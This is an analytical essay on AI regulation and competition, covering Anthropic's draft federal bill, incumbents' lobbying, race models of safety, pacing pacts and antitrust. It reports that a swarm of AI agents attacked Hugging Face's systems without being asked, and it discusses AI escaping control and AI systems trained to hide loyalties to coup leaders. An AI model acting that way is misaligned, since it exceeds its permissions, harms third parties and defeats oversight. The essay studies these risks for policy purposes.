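*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the text was a partial translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in requiring that developers can shut a model down. He defended the use of courts as a guard against abuse, comparing it with emergency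 orders for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. He added that even in workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without notice.

Amodei went further in a December 2026 post, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He conceded that the override of state law was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He had not read the text himself. He now wrote that federal rules should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. He still preferred relying on courts to giving officials free discretion, arguing that an agency that never has to justify its decisions may become lax about what it approves.

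Many of the features that angered safety advocates would reduce a regulatory moat. An official who must prove a case in court cannot quietly refuse a newcomer or leave its application in a queue. Cheap evaluators help a company with little money, while licensed evaluators may be scarce and expensive. The draft's initial 45-day suspension would cost the company from the earlier example up to $62 million if its $500 million in annual spending produced nothing during that time. However, a court could impose the suspension only after finding an imminent danger. If lawmakers strengthen the draft as its safety critics want, they will have to accept some added risk to entry or protect newcomers in other ways, such as with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

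### What large developers have lobbied for

The two criticisms of the draft also bear on the claim that incumbents want strict rules. Sacks saw a plan to burden startups, and Hashim saw a company protecting itself from the government. Both could be partly right, since a low compute threshold and a weak power to block would create paperwork for many companies but stop almost none of them, which would suit an incumbent fairly well. But a company trying to build a regulatory moat would probably not have exempted its smaller competitors from the main duties.

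The other large developers' actions fit Hashim's suspicion better. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publicly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and a way to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it just over a year after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. If these companies regarded strict rules as a moat, they opposed a bill that would have given them a substantial one. They probably expected its liability and legal uncertainty to cost them more than they would gain from having a few less rivals.

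In his December post, Amodei says he thought the bill would fail unless at least one large AI company was willing to stay neutral, but found that all of them disliked it far more than they disliked most legislation. He drafted alternatives and tried to soften the industry's opposition, but failed. Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious support, and the governor vetoed the bill. Amodei has an obvious reason to present his company as the exception, but the other companies' public positions match his account.

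SB 53 was weaker partly for the same reason. According to Amodei, its sponsors compromised so that a large developer other than Anthropic would at least stay neutral. He says Anthropic used the bill's passage to press for stronger bills in five other states and helped pass what he considers the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

The division over preemption, the federal override of state laws, was similar. OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to support it in 2025. In his August reply, Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to override all state rules with no federal approach in sight. Anthropic spent money fighting Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The leaked draft damaged that record because Anthropic was now itself offering Congress a version of preemption.

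The grounds for suspicion of Anthropic are strongest on open-weight models. When the Trump administration was considering limits on these models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it favours would remove what makes such models valuable.

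The general claim that incumbents want strict rules is mostly false for 2024 and 2025, when most of them worked to weaken or override the proposed rules. A particular company may still favour a restriction that would affect its competitors more than itself.

### How contestable the frontier is now

Where computing costs have already prevented competition, a rule can do little further damage. The changes of leadership and falling prices described in R Street's essay show rivalry among established companies. A newcomer still faces the high training costs that Vipra and Korinek described, and on the estimate above would spend $1.4 billion on a single training run before its first sale.

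xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, had models at or near the frontier by early 2025. They are the best evidence that outsiders can still enter the market. But each had a wealthy founder or parent company, so their success shows that entry is possible with a lot of money from backers willing to wait for a return, and is little guide to the chances of developers without such backing.

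Such a company also could not easily enter the market, make a profit and leave before incumbents respond. It can sell or rent out its chips, but it cannot recover the money it spent on computing for a model that a rival has overtaken. Baumol's theory fits the frontier poorly because sunk costs are large and a lead may last only months.

The theory fits much better just behind the frontier. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by months, and anyone with rented servers can download one and sell access to it. The seller doesn't have to train a model and can leave the market by cancelling the rental. The threat of such entry limits what incumbents can charge for anything except their newest abilities, so a rule that discouraged open-weight releases would probably help incumbents more than any reporting duty on frontier developers. The laws in the table do not forbid these releases, but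 entry depends more on how they and later laws treat a model once anyone can download it than on the exact cost of a safety report.

Data on entry could settle part of the dispute. The most useful record would list, by quarter, every company that trained its first model above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, starting at least two years before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53's in January 2026. If the rules deter companies, some should stay just below a threshold, training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or holding revenue slightly below $500 million. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, only the AI Act applies, so researchers could also check whether new developers in that range launch late in Europe or do not launch there, and compare them with developers just below it.

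The number of companies entering at the frontier may always be too small to tell whether a law reduced entry. If an average of four companies entered each year before a law and entry were random, there would be a 43 percent chance of seeing three or fewer the next year even if the law had no effect. Researchers would also need audited figures for compliance spending, records of the time each company lost to testing, and interviews with investors who turned down a challenger.

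## Whether fewer frontier developers would make AI safer

Some people accept that safety rules may leave fewer companies at the frontier and consider that an advantage. A pact to test models for longer works only if every party keeps it. If each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would comply would be 86 percent with three companies and only 60 percent with ten. A government would also need inspectors at three companies instead of ten. Fewer rivals may also give each company less reason to cut safety effort, an effect economists have tried to model.

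### The race to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only its precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can get ahead by skimping on safety when µ is small.

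Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

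With more teams, each wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Five teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
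| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Knowing rivals' capability makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams also increases the danger in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues consider, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. But extra teams do not always add risk. When skill matters most and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. When teams know nothing about capability and µ is 4, there is no risk with up to eight teams.

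Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond when a rival speeds up. The model therefore can't show whether the threat of a response would help a few developers keep to an agreement on safety.

### Later models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, even without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last.

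Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. Slowing down to match safety would lower their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it benefits the pair only if racing carries a risk of disaster of roughly 5 percent a year or more. Firms may therefore still race even when there are only two of them, the minimum for a race.

Information has the opposite effect in this model. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results are compatible because teams in a single contest use information only to see how close their rivals are, while those in a continuing relationship can also use it to catch cheating. Frontier developers seem closer to the continuing case, since they release models repeatedly and watch each other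 closely. This favours disclosure of what companies have built but not released.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of having more labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

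| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, with half the advantage from arriving first | 8% | 49% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

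The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparisons between rows are informative. Removing one of three labs cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. A rule that delays all three by a year lowers it slightly more, without removing any. The rule that cuts the risk to 6 percent would nearly stop capability research and stretch the period from 18 months to 69, a much stronger measure than most supporters of pacing have in mind.

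The result about the number of labs also depends on how danger adds up across them. Gan assumes that, at a given research share, total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra lab can lead the others to slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. But the paper finds that a cautious new entrant, such as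 a public project that puts safety first, can help.

### A lone leader and the threat of entry

Suppose mergers left a single frontier developer, and it could spend six months on tests that cut the chance of a disaster that would end its business from 5 percent to 2 percent. Without the tests, it has a 95 percent chance of keeping its business. With them, the chance is 98 percent × (1 − q), where q is the chance that a newcomer overtakes it during those six months and takes the whole market. The tests improve the developer's chance of keeping its business only if q is below about 3 percent.

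In a contestable market, the threat of entry keeps prices down even when there is only one seller, and the same threat can make a sole developer hurry. Having fewer firms therefore helps safety only if entry is also slow, which is what critics of a regulatory moat object to. A defender of licensing cannot consistently promise both that a licence will leave entry open and that it will slow the race by keeping newcomers out.

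Entry may be hard to slow. An essay in Lawfare argues that a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors, because its knowledge leaks to rivals who copy, distil and reverse-engineer it. It also argues that AI products have few network effects to keep a first mover dominant. Leaks make it more likely that someone overtakes the leader, but a lead that soon disappears is worth less. In Gan's table, halving the advantage from arriving first reduces the risk slightly more than removing a lab does.

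Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research advances the whole industry, so each takes the full danger into account and slows to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real open-source releases, however, come late, leave much research private and reach foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, not the danger of people misusing published findings. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that openness must make a race worse.

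*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads to premature releases, but that competition may instead lead firms to delay entry so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

A developer trying to catch up may be more dangerous than the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players moved forward one step for a safe choice and 1.5 steps for an unsafe one. Their unsafe choices reflected their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind, and risk appetite alone did not explain them. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers. But if the pattern carries over, a newcomer chasing the frontier has the strongest temptation to cut corners on safety, and a rule that exempts it until it reaches the frontier does nothing to reduce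 that temptation.

### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts more than 1,200 signatures and reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

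Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

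The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed later that month, provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because it is voluntary and has no provisions on speed. Even if audits led every lab to raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the model would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs would also race faster.

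Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. He also concedes a problem with Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes that others will copy its safety practices. This works best if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company can set that example from second place. This is a fair objection to the hope that one careful leader will make the others safe.

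### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among developers to slow down has the form of an agreement to limit output, which American courts usually condemn without hearing any justification. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement. Inspections, notices and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky.

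A safety defence might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring.

Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration also applied the moat argument to the waiver. Some senators were more receptive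 and tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's favourable response as acceptance. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief said the next day that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The weakest part of their case is probably the claim that an agreement existed,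 since executives can publicly support the same policy without promising each other anything.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A company that thinks it is moving too fast can slow down without one. But in Gan's model, if one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule of the same strictness would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. Gan finds that small acts of restraint can make rivals either slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize for leading relative to the rest of the business.

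The charge that the companies are forming a cartel is hard to answer because they would gain from a safety pact too. Gan defines the common rule as the one that maximises the labs' joint payoff, so the pact that cuts the risk is also the one a profit-seeking cartel would choose. Bueno de Mesquita draws a milder conclusion in UChicago News, that firms may want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The terms of an agreement are better evidence of which kind it is than the companies' gain. A safety pact has to limit dangerous training and testing schedules, but it doesn't have to fix prices, divide customers or keep newcomers out.

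Official guidance would be a smaller step than an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already lets rivals cooperate on safety or whether the antitrust agencies should clarify what they allow. Guidance would make it legally safer for companies to discuss test results, but it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so companies would still have reason to want a law before agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

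### Whom a speed limit holds back

Amodei says that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Suppose the leader is 12 months of progress ahead of a challenger. If a rule halves the leader's speed but not the challenger's, the gap closes in 24 months. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 12 months of progress, and the challenger needs 24 months to reach the leader's present position.

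An intermediate rule can also freeze the ranking, though less obviously. If the limit applies to anyone within three months of the frontier, the challenger gains on the leader for 18 months and then stays three months behind for as long as the rule lasts. A ceiling on capability would avoid this, because everyone could rise to the same level. The ranking would also stay open if the leader paused until either safety or its rival caught up, as Fudenberg and Koh describe.

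A leading developer that has to slow down also keeps its customers. It could move chips from research to serving those customers and cut its prices, which would make it harder for a challenger to earn the revenue it needs. And if the limit covers only released models, the leader can keep improving its private ones and be further ahead when the pause ends.

In the race models, letting challengers catch up increases risk because more companies are at the frontier when the limit ends. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up". A pacing rule that favours competition would therefore have to apply to each challenger as soon as it reaches the frontier. An absolute ceiling would do this without keeping the challenger behind the leader.

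### The case against relying on a few companies

Kapoor and Narayanan object to licensing because thousands of applications would share one model's flaws. The same objection applies to anything else that concentrates the market. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance a year of a failure that brings down every application built on it. If all applications run on one model, the chance of losing them all is 2 percent a year. If they are split equally among five models that fail independently, the chance of losing at least a fifth of them rises to 9.6 percent, but the chance of losing them all in the same year falls to about three in a billion.

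In the race models, by contrast, one developer's failure is a disaster for everyone, so five developers would mean a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The right calculation depends on the type of harm. Having several suppliers protects against outages and common security flaws, but not against a model that escapes control or helps someone start a pandemic. It is also doubtful that failures are independent, because developers use similar methods. Amodei says that milder versions of the Hugging Face incident have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

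A more serious danger is that someone uses AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do those people's jobs could remove this check. The leaders of a company or government might make the systems loyal to them personally, hide such loyalties during training, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. Keeping capabilities exclusive is easier with fewer developers, because no rival has a comparable system with which to detect or resist an attempt to seize power. A state that merged the leading labs to improve safety would give this opportunity to both its own officials and the merged lab's executives.

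Having fewer companies makes inspection cheaper but can make enforcement harder, because the regulator can become dependent on the companies it oversees. If a government buys most of its AI from two suppliers, withdrawing one supplier's model for safety reasons could disrupt the government's own work. Those suppliers would also employ most of the experts the regulator needs to judge the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it.

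Amodei replies that AI concentrates power even without regulation. In his exchange with Baker, he added that fair institutions can spread power by basing decisions on rules and evidence, much as a court protects vulnerable people better than a mob would. This is a good argument for independent regulators and courts, but not for having fewer companies. If power is going to concentrate anyway, the remaining rivals are more valuable as a check.

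Vipra and Korinek, who expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, propose using both antitrust law and regulation. Antitrust authorities would keep the market open to challengers and stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products built on its models. Regulators would set standards for safety, reliability and other qualities that competition might not protect. Their plan doesn't require deciding how many companies would be safe, but the standards have to cover every frontier developer. Otherwise, keeping the market open would also keep developers under pressure to race.

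Researchers could test which side is nearer the truth by studying how companies behave under competitive pressure. If developers shorten their safety tests when a newcomer is catching up, even while they have few established rivals, reducing the number of firms will do little without a barrier to entry. If testing time depends mainly on the number of rivals, mergers look more useful. Researchers would need the dates on which each company finished training, tested and released its models, and independent estimates of how far behind the nearest competitor was.

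Cases in which one company holds back a model would show whether rivals slow down too or take its customers. Incident reports could show whether serious flaws appear in several developers' models at once. If they do, having more suppliers protects less than the simple calculation suggests. The hardest thing to observe is whether a regulator would act against a company its own government depends on. Banking and defence procurement may offer the best comparisons until such a case arises in AI.
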